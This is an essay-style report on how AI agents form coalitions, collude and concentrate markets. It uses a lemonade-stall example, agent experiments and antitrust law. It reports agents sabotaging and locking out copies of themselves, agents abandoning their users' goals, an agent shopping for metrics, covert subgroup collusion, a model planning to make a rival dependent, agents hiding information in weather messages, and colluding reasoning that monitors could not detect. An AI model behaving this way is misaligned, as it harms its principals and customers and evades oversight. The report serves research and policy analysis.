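Current AI agents mostly pursue the goals in their instructions, even against copies of themselves, but some have given up those goals in negotiations to end a conflict. Anyone who lends to an agent or shares a van with it needs to know whether it is likely to keep to its goals.

Agent A might team up with whoever helps it carry out the student's instruction, with agents that run on the same model, or with whoever offers the best deal. If it chooses partners based on the instruction, the people who write prompts also largely decide which coalitions form. If it chooses the best deal, it may trade away its principal's goal like anything else it controls.

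### Why an owner might not ask for profit

An owner who cares only about profit can sometimes earn more by giving an agent a different goal. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, proved this for firms run by hired managers. In their model, each owner first chooses a mix of profit and sales revenue for the manager to maximise:

manager's goal = α × profit + (1 − α) × revenue = revenue − α × cost

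The managers then learn each other's goals and compete. A manager with an α below 1 acts as if production cost less than it does. This is called strategic delegation, and it works because the rival's manager responds to the goal.

Suppose A and B are the only sellers on the street, and each decides every morning how many cups to make. Each cup costs $1 to make. The price settles at the level where customers buy every cup, which is $5 minus $1 for every 60 cups they make in total.

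| A's goal | B's goal | A's cups | B's cups | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Profit | 80 | 80 | $2.33 | $107 | $107 |
| Revenue | Profit | 120 | 60 | $2.00 | $120 | $60 |
| Revenue | Revenue | 100 | 100 | $1.67 | $67 | $67 |

When A's owner asks for revenue, A ignores the cost of lemons and makes more cups. B still maximizes profit, so it makes fewer, and A's owner earns $13 more. But B's owner can also ask for revenue, and then both earn only $67. Asking for revenue pays better whatever the other owner does, so the choice of goal is itself a prisoner's dilemma. If the owners can choose any mix of profit and revenue, Fershtman and Judd's formula gives an α of 0.2. Each agent then treats a cup that costs $1 to make as if it cost 20 cents. The price is $1.80, and each owner earns about $77.

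The result reverses when agents compete on price. Suppose A sells lemonade and B sells iced tea, and each sells 160 − 200 × its own price + 160 × the other's price. If both agents maximise profit, they charge $1.50 and earn $50 each. Each owner gains by making its agent less aggressive, because the other agent will respond to a higher price by raising its own price. The formula has each agent treat a cup as costing about $1.22, which raises the price to about $1.68 and each owner's profit to about $63. Customers pay more even though the owners never spoke and both agents followed their instructions.

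Sklivas (1987) found the same contrast between the two kinds of competition. Evidence from human managers offers some support too. Aggarwal and Samwick (1996), in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, argue that the need to soften competition helps explain why shareholders don't give executives stronger financial incentives.

An inherited goal can make A a harsh competitor if its founder told it to sell as much lemonade as possible, or an accommodating one if the founder told it never to sell cheaply. Rivals have more reason to believe A will keep pursuing the goal if nobody can revise it, since a living owner might change the prompt tomorrow. The goal also affects what A would want from a cartel. Three stalls sharing the street would agree on a price of $3 if they wanted profit, but would prefer $2.50 if they wanted revenue. An agent told to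 sell as many cups as possible would have no reason to join.

All this depends on rivals knowing the goal. Fershtman and Judd expect managers to learn it by dealing with each other repeatedly. An AI agent's owner could publish the prompt, although rivals would want proof that the agent uses it. The effect also shrinks with more sellers. With ten stalls choosing quantities, each agent would treat a cup as costing 64 cents instead of 20, which is closer to plain profit-seeking.

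Some evidence suggests that principals' goals carry through to what their agents achieve. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Imas and colleagues in which the results of delegated negotiations still varied substantially depending on who delegated. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes an experiment by Erlei in which public-spirited experts could outcompete selfish ones by delegating to a language model with a published objective. When the objective was not public, customers trusted the models less than human experts.

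### Three copies with incompatible tasks

Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting instructions. Each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time. With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

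The conflicts that ended did so in one of three ways. In some runs, one agent won by force, locking the others out. In others, all but one gave up and refused to escalate, which Anthropic calls passivity. The rest ended in a truce, in which all three agreed to stand down or settle the matter another way. In many of the successful truces, the agents apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in.

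Mythos 5 ended about 118 of its 120 runs (98%) in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But in some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not always better at coordinating, since they can also use force sooner.

The copies ran the same model but fought because their tasks differed. This is good evidence that sharing a model does not automatically make agents allies, though it is weaker evidence about copies that know from the start they are dealing with copies.

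### When peace is disloyal

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language made the program run best. The losers kept the agreement and handed the program over to the winner, which was disloyal to their users because it meant giving up on what they had asked for. The agent that wanted Rust stayed loyal to its user throughout. It had looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, while reminding itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

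The losing users might still have approved of the contest beforehand. Suppose getting the language they asked for is worth $90 to each user and an endless fight is worth nothing. A fair contest gives each user a one-in-three chance, worth $30 on average. But once an agent has lost, its user gets nothing and would rather it kept fighting. An agent that always went back to its instruction after losing could not make such a deal, because the others would expect it to break its word. So a principal who wants an agent that can settle disputes has to accept that it will sometimes lose and keep to the result.

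A human lawyer can negotiate a settlement but normally needs the client's approval to accept it. The agents that asked for a human came closer to this standard than those that held a contest. However, asking takes time, and an agent whose owner has died has nobody to ask.

A truce can also harm outsiders. On the lemonade street, a price war is a conflict and the $3 price is a truce. The students would be delighted with that truce, but their customers would pay more for lemonade. The price floors in Anthropic's pricing game were the same kind of truce. A high rate of truces is therefore a good sign only if the agents' principals, and anyone else the truces affect, would accept the terms.

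Developers may find it hard to train agents that are neither too stubborn nor too willing to give in. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately coordinated with one another. He reports that OpenAI partly attributes agents' deference to other agents to training them to work under a coordinating agent. Training agents to resist exploitation could make them too stubborn, since an agent that holds more tightly to its goal may also be harder for its own principal to correct.

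### Copies act alike but do not take sides

Agents that share a model often make the same choice without meaning to help one another. In one software project, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for a branch. Those 18 had all come online at the same time. In a writing workshop, several of Anthropic's agents gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Although the agents in this group could talk to each other, those working on similar projects ran into similar failures.

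The copies that defected together in a repeated prisoner's dilemma show the difference between similarity and loyalty. Loyal copies would have gone on cooperating.

Similarity can nevertheless make a coalition last longer. Suppose A, B and C have agreed on a price, and each has a 10% chance of breaking the agreement each day. If they decide independently, all three keep to it on 73% of days and all three break it on one day in 1,000. If they always decide alike, they all keep to it on 90% of days and all break it on the other 10%. A coalition of copies therefore breaks down less often, but when it does, every member breaks the agreement at once, much as a mutual-aid pool fails when all its members suffer losses together. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models.

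Knowing that the other player is a copy can change an agent's behaviour, but not in a consistent direction. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a 20-round game. In each round, each player received 10 points and could put any of them into a pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each player ended the round with 16 points if both contributed everything, and with 10 if neither contributed.

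In the main experiment, Long and Teplica told some models that they were playing against themselves, although each was playing a different model. When both prompts asked for the common good, the models contributed between 0.4 and 2.8 points a round less than when they thought they were facing "another AI agent". When both prompts asked for selfish play, they contributed between 2 and 3.3 points more. A selfish player might reason that a copy will choose as it does, so contributing would earn it more points. However, the differences mostly shrank to less than a point when Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and no longer asked for reasons. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

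### Labels and past treatment

Agents sometimes form factions by model family, but they seem to follow the name they see rather than the actual model. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested between 9 and 25 agents from up to five model families in games where the whole group had to elect a leader or vote members out. No agent gained by supporting its own family. The study scored how closely the factions matched the families, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

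With no labels, the score was between 0.02 and 0.08. It rose to between 0.24 and 0.76 when the agents could see one another's families. Factions followed the labels even when Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled the labels so that every agent had the wrong one, and they also formed around arbitrary colours. Labelled groups used 55% more tokens on average, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

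Agents favour their own group less when they could keep the points for themselves. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, sorted agents into groups with arbitrary names and had them divide ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider. Among the 12 OpenAI models most sensitive to labels, the label alone typically gave the insider about six extra points when the agent could keep none for itself, but only about two when it could keep some.

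The agents were influenced more by what they had seen others do than by their group label. After ten rounds of play, most models favoured their own group by several points more than the label alone could explain. When Chen replaced the real rounds with an invented history in which the agent's own group favoured outsiders, all 15 OpenAI models favoured outsiders too. Most of them also preferred a generous outsider to a stingy member of their own group. The size of these effects depended on the wording of the prompt, especially for weaker models.

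Chen also tested whether a better offer could lure agents away. Groups started with very different amounts of wealth, and each agent could move to another group for free. On eight of the 15 models no agent moved, and on six more at most 10% did. A direct invitation from a richer group persuaded most agents on some weaker models but almost none on several stronger ones. This is a rather weak test of whether a better offer sways agents, because moving did not change an agent's own wealth. But after two members of their group mistreated them and the rest went along with it, at least 92% of agents on 14 models gave up three of their ten points to leave.

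### A hidden goal inside a team

Sharing a task with a team does not stop agents from serving a smaller group within it. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, gave teams of agents joint tasks such as transferring hospital patients, assigning software work and scheduling meetings. They then gave some members a hidden objective and measured whether those members did better at the others' expense. Their model of divided loyalty uses a weight λ between 0 and 1:

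agent's goal = (1 − λ) × team's result + λ × subgroup's result

Suppose one delivery route saves the street $45, of which A and B get $30, while another saves $40, of which they get $38. When λ is 0, A and B choose the first route, and they switch to the second when λ exceeds 5/13, or about 0.38. The street then saves $5 less, and C could easily blame bad traffic for the difference.

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models with a private channel between two team members. Without being told to favour each other, the pair gained an advantage over the rest of the team on 11 models. That count alone is weak evidence, since 11 or more models would show a gain about a third of the time if the channel made no difference. When the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint reward, they gained an advantage on 15 models, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The instruction seems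 to have mattered more than the private channel, although the channel also gave the pair more room to communicate.

Whether collusion succeeded also depended on the agents' roles. In the hospital task, subgroups that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually got what they wanted, while the team's overall result stayed close to normal. Subgroups made up only of department agents often failed. Some agents planned to collude in their messages but then acted normally, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". An auditor who read only the messages would accuse some agents that did no harm, and one who looked only at the team's result could miss a subgroup that was taking more than its share.

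### Goal, model or deal?

The principal's goal has the strongest support of the three. Identical copies worked against each other when given conflicting tasks, and prompting agents to favour a subgroup had a clearer effect than a private channel alone. This is moderately strong evidence about current models working for a few hours, but much weaker evidence about agents that have to keep to a goal for years. Mythos 5's contests also show that an agent can give up its goal even in a short conflict.

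The second influence on agents' behavior is the deal on offer. In Vending-Bench Arena, models from different developers formed cartels when they expected to profit and broke them when cheating was more profitable. These deals served the agents' goals, so it is hard to separate the influence of the deal from that of the goal. The contests are the clearest case of a deal overriding an instruction, but they occurred in only a few runs.

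The evidence that a shared model creates loyalty is the weakest, though a shared model clearly makes agents behave alike. None of these experiments tested all three influences against one another. A researcher could do so by giving agent A the same goal as B, the same model as C and a better offer from D, then seeing which it joins.

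## Do ties among agents concentrate markets?

Ties among agents can raise prices even if no agent proposes a deal, but nobody has measured how often this happens in real markets. An agent that is loyal to its owner will still compete less hard against a rival if its owner shares in that rival's profits. Agents may also depend on the same few suppliers, or lose business to rivals with better models. But agents that fund one another can also bring in new sellers, which lowers prices.

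### Owning part of a rival

To see how cross-holdings (stakes in a competitor) affect prices, suppose A and B are the only sellers, have no costs and each choose how much to sell. The price is 1 minus their total output. If A gives a weight of λ to B's profit and a weight of 1 to its own, it chooses its output qA to maximise

(qA + λ × qB) × (1 − qA − qB)

Selling more lowers the price that both A and B receive. The larger λ is, the more A cares about B's loss and the sooner it stops expanding. Its best output satisfies

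1 − 2qA − (1 + λ) × qB = 0

If B has the same λ, each sells 1/(3 + λ) and the price is (1 + λ)/(3 + λ). When each seller owns 25% of the other, λ is 0.25. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the lemonade street when A and B choose quantities.

| Ties between the sellers | Output of each | Price | Lemonade price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | $2.33 |
| A owns 25% of B | A 0.273, B 0.364 | 0.364 | $2.45 |
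| Each owns 25% of the other | 0.308 | 0.385 | $2.54 |
| Each values the other's profit as its own (λ = 1) | 0.250 | 0.500 | $3.00 |

When each seller holds 25% of the other, each earns 6.5% more than with no stakes and customers buy almost 8% less, even if neither seller sends a message or threatens a price war. The effect is smaller when only A holds a stake, as it would after financing B, because B keeps competing as before and takes some of the sales that A gives up.

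The form of finance also affects how hard A competes with B. A fixed loan gives A no share of B's extra profit, so A has little reason to compete less while B is doing well, though it does have a reason to avoid a price war that could bankrupt B before B repays. A stake or a revenue share softens competition even when B is doing well, because A earns more when B does.

Ties do not always raise prices. If agents A and B each hold 25% of the other's stall and customers buy only from the cheapest stall, A will still undercut B when they compete on price for a single day. The whole market's profit is worth more to A than half of it plus a quarter of B's half. But if they compete every day, the cross-holdings make a tacit cartel easier to sustain, because the minimum discount factor δ needed to keep up the monopoly price falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

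The students themselves could also swap shares. If each student ended up with 75% of one stall and 25% of the other, each agent would value its rival's profit a third as much as its own, and the price in the simple model would be 0.4. This is a small version of common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in competing firms.

### The dispute over airlines

The best-known evidence on common ownership comes from American airlines, many of which share large institutional investors. Regulators usually measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results, so two equal sellers score 5,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. An extended index also counts ownership ties. Two equal sellers would score 6,250 on it if each gave the other's profit a weight, λ, of 0.25 relative to its own.

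Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, found that taking common ownership into account raised measured concentration among airlines by about 2,000 points. This was ten times the increase that the American merger guidelines of the time presumed likely to enhance market power. The study also found that fares on a given route tended to rise when common ownership did. The pattern held when the analysis used only the ownership changes caused by two large asset managers combining. This makes the finding more convincing, because conditions on particular air routes are unlikely to have prompted the combination.

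Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone later concluded the opposite, that common ownership has no anticompetitive effects in the airline industry. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu reject this in a published reply. Tecu (2021), in *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years*, still describes common ownership as a likely cause of higher fares.

The extended index depends on market shares as well as ownership. If a small airline leaves a route, the index and fares may both rise even if no investor has bought shares. A correlation between the two could then reflect the loss of a competitor rather than common ownership.

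The effect may also depend on what else the investors own. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* tests a model by José Azar and Xavier Vives in which ties across industries encourage firms to expand. An investor who owns both stalls might want expensive lemonade, but one who also owns the café and the bookshop might prefer cheap lemonade, which leaves customers more to spend there. Consistent with the model, airline fares rose with common ownership within the industry and fell with common ownership across industries. Common ownership by the three largest index-fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, was associated with lower fares, and common ownership by other shareholders with higher ones.

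Economists still disagree about whether common ownership raised airline fares, and any effect probably differs between kinds of investor. They also disagree about how an investor's interest would reach the manager who sets the price. The investor must want softer competition and have enough influence to get it, and the manager needs a reason to go along, usually pay. This link could be much more direct for AI agents. If a student tells A to maximise the total value of its wallet, and the wallet contains a quarter of B, the instruction already gives A a reason to raise B's profit. The airline studies may therefore understate the effect among agents, although a principal could prevent it by telling its agent to ignore such stakes when setting prices.

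### A few suppliers behind many sellers

Agents that own no part of one another may still depend on the same suppliers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026, according to the advisory *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence. The opinion covers agents of all kinds, including those that mainly write text or code, so the figure does not measure the three companies' share of autonomous trading.

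Suppose A, B and C compete so fiercely that they charge only what a cup costs them. All three need the same provider's model, and the provider charges them a fee of f dollars per cup. The price of a cup is then 1 + f dollars, and the provider earns 60 × f × (4 − f) dollars a day. It earns the most by setting the fee at $2. Customers then pay $3, the same as under a cartel, and the provider collects the whole $240 while the stalls earn nothing.

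Real providers have less power than this. They usually charge by the token and cannot set a separate fee for lemonade, and the three largest compete with one another. Developers can also download open-weight models and run them themselves. The Autorité finds that developers are most dependent when they reach a model through an API, a connection to software on the provider's servers.

The Autorité considers it easier to launch an agent than to make it grow. A new developer can rent a model, but Microsoft can put its agent in Office, Google can build its own into Android phones and Meta can add one to WhatsApp. These large companies also have more data on how people use their products. Running an agent is expensive, since the cost increases with use and tasks with many steps need more computing. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless became large without controlling the whole supply chain. Many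 people use several agents at once, which limits the power of any one provider, but an agent that has stored a long history of its user's preferences is hard to replace.

Online shops could come to depend on agents too. The Autorité estimates that less than 5% of traffic to e-commerce sites comes directly from AI agents, and expects the share could reach 20% to 25% by 2030. An agent that shows only a few offers considerably influences which shops get customers, and its developer might favour its own services or its partners'. These are risks rather than findings of wrongdoing, and the Autorité notes that shopping entirely through an agent was not yet available in France.

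It also calls for vigilance about large digital companies buying stakes in competing agent developers. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic. Such an investment helps a challenger grow but also gives the investor a reason to compete less aggressively with it.

Payment companies could become another bottleneck, since a stablecoin issuer can freeze a seller's wallet. A market could therefore have hundreds of independent sellers and still depend on one or two companies that can shut any of them down.

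### One menu for a whole market

Agents may also share an interface, the software that presents them with their options. The October 2026 simulation in *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* tested whether the order of a menu could change how much a whole market borrows. In each of 15 rounds, borrowers could borrow to buy more of the token they used as collateral, sell tokens to repay debt, or do nothing. The order in which the menu listed these actions gave borrowers no useful information.

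The experiment had 12 pairs of markets with 15 borrowers each. In one market of each pair, every borrower saw the same randomly assigned order. In the other, the six possible orders were spread across the borrowers. Both markets started with the same debts and received the same news.

Listing borrowing before repayment led to much more debt. All four markets that listed borrowing first ended with more debt than their paired markets, and all four that listed repayment first ended with less. If the order had no effect, a difference this large would arise in only 2 of 8,100 possible arrangements. The borrowing-first markets ended with an average debt of $11,435, 58% more than the $7,218 in the repayment-first markets. The study calculated that if the token had then lost 30% of its value, lenders would have lost $630 per market in the borrowing-first markets and $151 in the repayment-first markets.

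A borrowing limit corrected only part of this. It blocked many requests for new loans, but no rule required borrowers to sell tokens and repay. In a reconstruction that held the borrowers' requests fixed, the market's rules removed 59% of the difference in borrowing but only 7% of the difference in repayment.

Decisions were also far more concentrated than the mix of models suggested. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models each ran a third of the borrowers, but the Llama borrowers bought 86% of the tokens sold on credit, the Mistral borrowers bought the rest, and the Qwen borrowers never traded. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which regulators use to measure market concentration, three equal shares score about 3,300, while these shares of credit purchases score about 7,500. Counting the models in a market can therefore overstate how varied its decisions are.

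All three models were small, and no simulated lender lost money during the runs. Larger models mostly did nothing in a static test without news. They traded when news arrived, and the menu's order affected their debt about a quarter as much as it affected the small models' debt in the same kind of market. Developers can also reduce the problem by redesigning the interface, which roughly halved the effect of the order on individual borrowing requests.

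### When some agents bargain better

Independent agents with plenty of suppliers can still end up with very different shares of the gains if some bargain better than others. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each person, and Anthropic gave each a $100 budget. The agents then posted offers and haggled in a chat channel without checking back with anyone. In the run whose deals people later honored by exchanging the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

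Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

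The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice, and rated the fairness of their deals almost exactly the same as people with Opus did. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if people had no preference. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference, so a better prompt may not make up for a weaker model.

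These results show that a stronger model earns more from each deal, but its user would take over a market only if that advantage grew. A seller who earns 13% more on each sale could buy more stock and an even better model, while rivals who didn't notice their loss would have no reason to switch. If the better agent cost an extra $100 a month, it would pay for itself only for sellers with at least $750 in monthly sales, so large sellers would increase their lead. Charging by use weakens this effect, because a small seller then pays only for the few negotiations it needs.

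*Project Deal* ran for a week with volunteers from a single company, who could not reinvest their gains. To test whether the gap grows, Anthropic could run the market for many rounds and let people choose and pay for their own model.

### Buying from a competitor

An agent can also try to become its rival's supplier. Andon Labs reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competing vending-machine business into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the rival's prices. The model described this as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

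On the lemonade street, suppose B can buy its cups and lemons only from A, which charges B $3 for the supplies for each cup and pays $1 for them itself. B cannot sell a cup below $3 without losing money. A earns $2 on every cup, whichever stall sells it, so it has no reason to undercut B. Customers pay the monopoly price even though there are two stalls. If another supplier offers B the same goods for $1.20, A loses nearly all of its power to keep the price high.

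Fable 5's remark is evidence of a plan, but the plan does not seem to have made the model the strongest competitor, since it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in those games. Notes titled *Andon Labs* list the same tactic among the unusual behaviours of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Under that test's prompt, only the most profitable agents would keep operating after a year and the rest would be shut down, which gave the models a strong reason to weaken their rivals.

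Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* describes a more direct route to concentration in Andon Labs' tests, where one model paid its competitors to leave a market and raised its prices once it was alone. In other cases, models pooled their orders to get bulk discounts. Trade between rivals can therefore lower costs or create dependence. Agents that place a joint order can still buy elsewhere, whereas Fable 5's plan depended on its rival being unable to do so.

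### Funding new competitors

Loans and investments can also bring in sellers that a bank would turn away. A bank that spends $200 assessing each application will not consider the festival loan discussed earlier, which creates only $40 of value. An agent that can check a borrower's payment records for a few cents might consider it, if it can also deal with borrowers that disappear.

Suppose A and B sell lemonade at $2.33 and each earn $107 a day when D looks for money to open a third stall. If an outsider lends D the money, the price falls to $2 and each stall earns $60 a day. If A provides the money in return for 25% of D, the price falls to $2.07 and A earns $68 a day, including its share of D's profit. Customers gain nearly as much from a new stall funded by a rival as from an independent one.

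But A was earning $107 before D arrived, so it would rather D never opened. A has a reason to fund D only if D could get the money elsewhere. New competition therefore depends mainly on lenders that have no stake in the existing stalls, such as an agent that sells umbrellas in another town.

Ties can also cancel out the benefit of a new competitor. If A, B and D each gave a weight of 0.25 to each other's profits, the price would return to $2.33, as though D had never opened. In this model, ties cancel the effect of the nth seller's arrival if every seller gives each rival's profit a weight of 1/(n − 1)². That weight is 0.25 with three sellers and about 0.012 with ten. An investor with a small stake in every stall could therefore offset the arrival of the tenth, although the price would already be much lower by then.

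Funding also helps with only some obstacles to competition. It can pay for D's cups and computing but cannot put D's shopping agent on every Android phone. If the Autorité is right that growing in a market is harder than entering it, finance between agents may produce many small sellers without threatening the largest ones.

### Which effect is larger?

To find out whether new sellers lower prices more than ties among agents raise them, researchers would need to know who funds each agent and on what terms, and to track prices, sales, entry and exit before and after the funding. Records would have to identify the model and payment provider behind each agent, and the people or companies that receive the profits, not just their wallets.

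The most informative comparison would be between newcomers funded by rivals and newcomers funded by outsiders. If ties matter most, prices should rise after a seller buys part of an existing competitor, even when the two exchange no messages, and larger stakes should raise prices further. If new competition matters more, markets with easier credit should have more sellers and lower prices, and the new sellers should survive after repaying their loans.

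Sellers may invest in a rival because they expect it to do well, so a before-and-after comparison could mislead. A merger between two funds that hold stakes in many agents would provide a better test, as one between asset managers did for airlines. So would a lender's decision to stop funding newcomers for reasons unrelated to the markets they wanted to enter. If prices then rose where the lender had been active and stayed the same elsewhere, its loans had probably been keeping prices down.

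## Can law and market design permit cooperation and stop collusion?

Competition law gives authorities a strong case against agents that agree on a price by message, but it usually permits agents to reach the same price by watching one another. Technical rules could prevent some of this coordination, but many of them would also obstruct stalls that are only sharing a van.

### What competition law forbids

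Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp explains that each of these terms requires an agreement between two or more independent actors. American courts therefore look at how sellers arrived at a price, not only at how high it is. A, B and C break Section 1 by fixing a price if they agree to charge $1.20 a cup, but not if each settles on $3 without any agreement, even though customers then pay far more.

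European law is somewhat wider than American law. Article 101 of the EU treaty and Chapter I of the UK's Competition Act 1998 prohibit "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, but don't reach an agreement. Suppose A tells B and C on Friday that it will charge $3 from Monday. B and C don't reply, but they raise their prices too. A European authority could treat this as a concerted practice, while an American prosecutor would have to persuade a court that it amounted to an agreement.

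Tacit collusion usually escapes both kinds of law because nothing passes between the sellers except prices that everyone can see. A ban would be hard to write, because an order to ignore rivals' prices would stop A from following B up to $3 but also from following D down to $2.90. Legislators have had little reason to try, since people are bad at colluding without talking. Riemer and colleagues argue that the law's tolerance rests on this weakness and makes no sense for software that doesn't share it. The economist Tibor Scitovsky, quoted by Hovenkamp, raised a similar worry in 1941, when he wrote that firms that learn from experience will sooner or later act as though they had combined.

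### Agreeing by message and matching in silence

Suppose A emails B and C to propose $3, and both accept. Riemer and colleagues think prosecutors could readily act on this under current law, because the emails are direct evidence of a deal. It is less clear who made the deal. Hovenkamp notes that the Sherman Act does not specify who must agree, but writes that algorithmic collusion requires human participation and that liability depends on what the humans agreed to do. The three students agreed to nothing, since each only told an agent to earn as much as it could. None of the cases Hovenkamp discusses settles whether the law covers this situation.

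A court might compare A to a sales manager. A company is normally liable if its manager joins a cartel on the job, even if the owners did not know, and a student who lets A set prices has delegated a similar power. In a 2016 example from the CMA, two poster sellers themselves agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software only to carry out the agreement. In March 2026 the CMA told businesses to make sure they understand any technology that shapes their prices, so claiming not to know what A was doing would probably not help a student much.

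Investigators can use agents' written messages only if they can understand them. The CMA cites an experiment in which AI agents that had been told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a message about the weather. Lemonade stalls have ordinary reasons to discuss the weather, so an investigator could miss such a message between them.

If A simply raises its price to $3 and the others follow, an American court has no agreement to punish. The CMA can also open a market investigation, which may allow it to remedy the effects of coordination without proving that the firms reached any understanding. It could then look for ways to change the market, for example by making it easier for a fourth stall to open.

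### Rivals that use one pricing service

Suppose the three stalls send their costs, prices and sales to the same pricing service. If the service only sends back averages, Hovenkamp classes this as an information exchange, which is often lawful. The US Supreme Court condemned one such exchange in the timber trade in 1921 and allowed another in 1925. If the service also asks each stall to commit to the price it recommends, the arrangement becomes a "hub-and-spoke" cartel, in which each stall agrees with the service and the stalls never have to contact one another.

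RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to large American landlords, faced claims of this second kind. According to the claims, landlords supplied private data, agreed to charge the rents the software recommended, and reasonably believed that their competitors were doing the same. The Justice Department later settled with the company through a consent decree, which a court can enforce.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a 2025 case about hotel software, the federal appeals court for the western states found no unlawful agreement. The hotels mostly followed the recommended prices, and an "autopilot" feature could upload them automatically, but nobody required the hotels to accept them. Hovenkamp thinks the court was wrong. The court's reasoning would favor autonomous agents, because an agent can constantly follow a service's recommendations without ever promising to.

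In July 2026 the Justice Department negotiated a further decree with Willow Bridge, a property manager that used RealPage. The decree goes beyond price-fixing by barring landlords that are in a position to discuss prices with one another from exchanging competitively relevant pricing information. The department said that Willow Bridge and other landlords had discussed both rents and the settings of RealPage's software. Agents could do the same by comparing prompts. For example, agent A could reveal its price to B and C without stating it, by telling them that it always adds $2 to its costs.

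California has amended its antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, to prohibit distributing a shared pricing algorithm while coercing others to adopt its recommendations. The reform also helps plaintiffs who have no direct evidence of a conspiracy. Hovenkamp reports a challenge under the new law to software that uses data from competing petrol stations and can change the prices on their pumps. He also expects the law to produce a different result in a case like *Gibson*. A different result seems doubtful if a court reads "coerces" in its ordinary sense, because the hotels were free to reject the recommendations.

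Under the CMA's stricter position, a business may be breaking the law if it could reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody told it that. Three stalls that merely run on the same language model, and give it no private data about one another, may still set prices that move together. Such correlation is not an agreement, and none of these rules clearly covers the stalls' situation.

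### Mutual aid and shared cost data

Cooperation can create legal trouble even when its purpose is harmless. Suppose A, B and C run a mutual-aid pool that supplies ice when a cooler breaks. To set fair contributions, they tell one another what they pay for ice, lemons and electricity. American courts would probably treat this as an information exchange, which might be lawful by itself and still count as a "plus factor", evidence that strengthens a price-fixing case. The UK's CMA regards information as competitively sensitive if it reduces uncertainty in the market and could influence a competitor's strategy, and a rival's costs can do both.

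Verified cost records would help a cartel by settling whether C was exaggerating how cheap its lemons were. Even a shared van's records would show how many lemons each stall takes. If A secretly sold discounted cups to an office, the other stalls would be able to tell from its extra lemons.

But the pool needs only records of breakdowns and the price of ice. An independent administrator could collect these and tell each stall only what it owes. The stalls could also limit their messages to requests for help. A rule expelling any member that cut its price would be very hard to defend as mutual aid.

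### Is existing law enough?

People who think existing law is enough point out that courts have long inferred agreements from indirect evidence, with help from economists. They add that human managers may lawfully watch a rival's price and respond to it, and that a stricter rule for software could penalise ordinary business, including the price-matching that customers like.

Riemer and colleagues reply that high prices often have innocent causes, such as a shortage of sellers, so an authority that looks only at prices will miss some collusion and punish some firms that did nothing wrong. They also doubt that an agent's written reasoning will reveal its intent. By adjusting a model's internal activity, they moved its prices from almost competitive to highly collusive. They then gave the agents' reasoning to seven language models, none of which could reliably identify the colluding agents,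 so an investigator with complete logs might also be unable to.

Existing law looks adequate for agents that agree by message, provided courts hold principals responsible for what their agents agree to. It also covers services that pool private data, although American courts disagree about how much it matters that a client can reject a price. Matching prices without communicating is lawful, so better evidence would not bring it under existing law. The case for new law therefore depends mainly on how often agents collude this way in real markets, and the best evidence on that still comes from the German petrol stations.

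### Who answers for an agent's deal?

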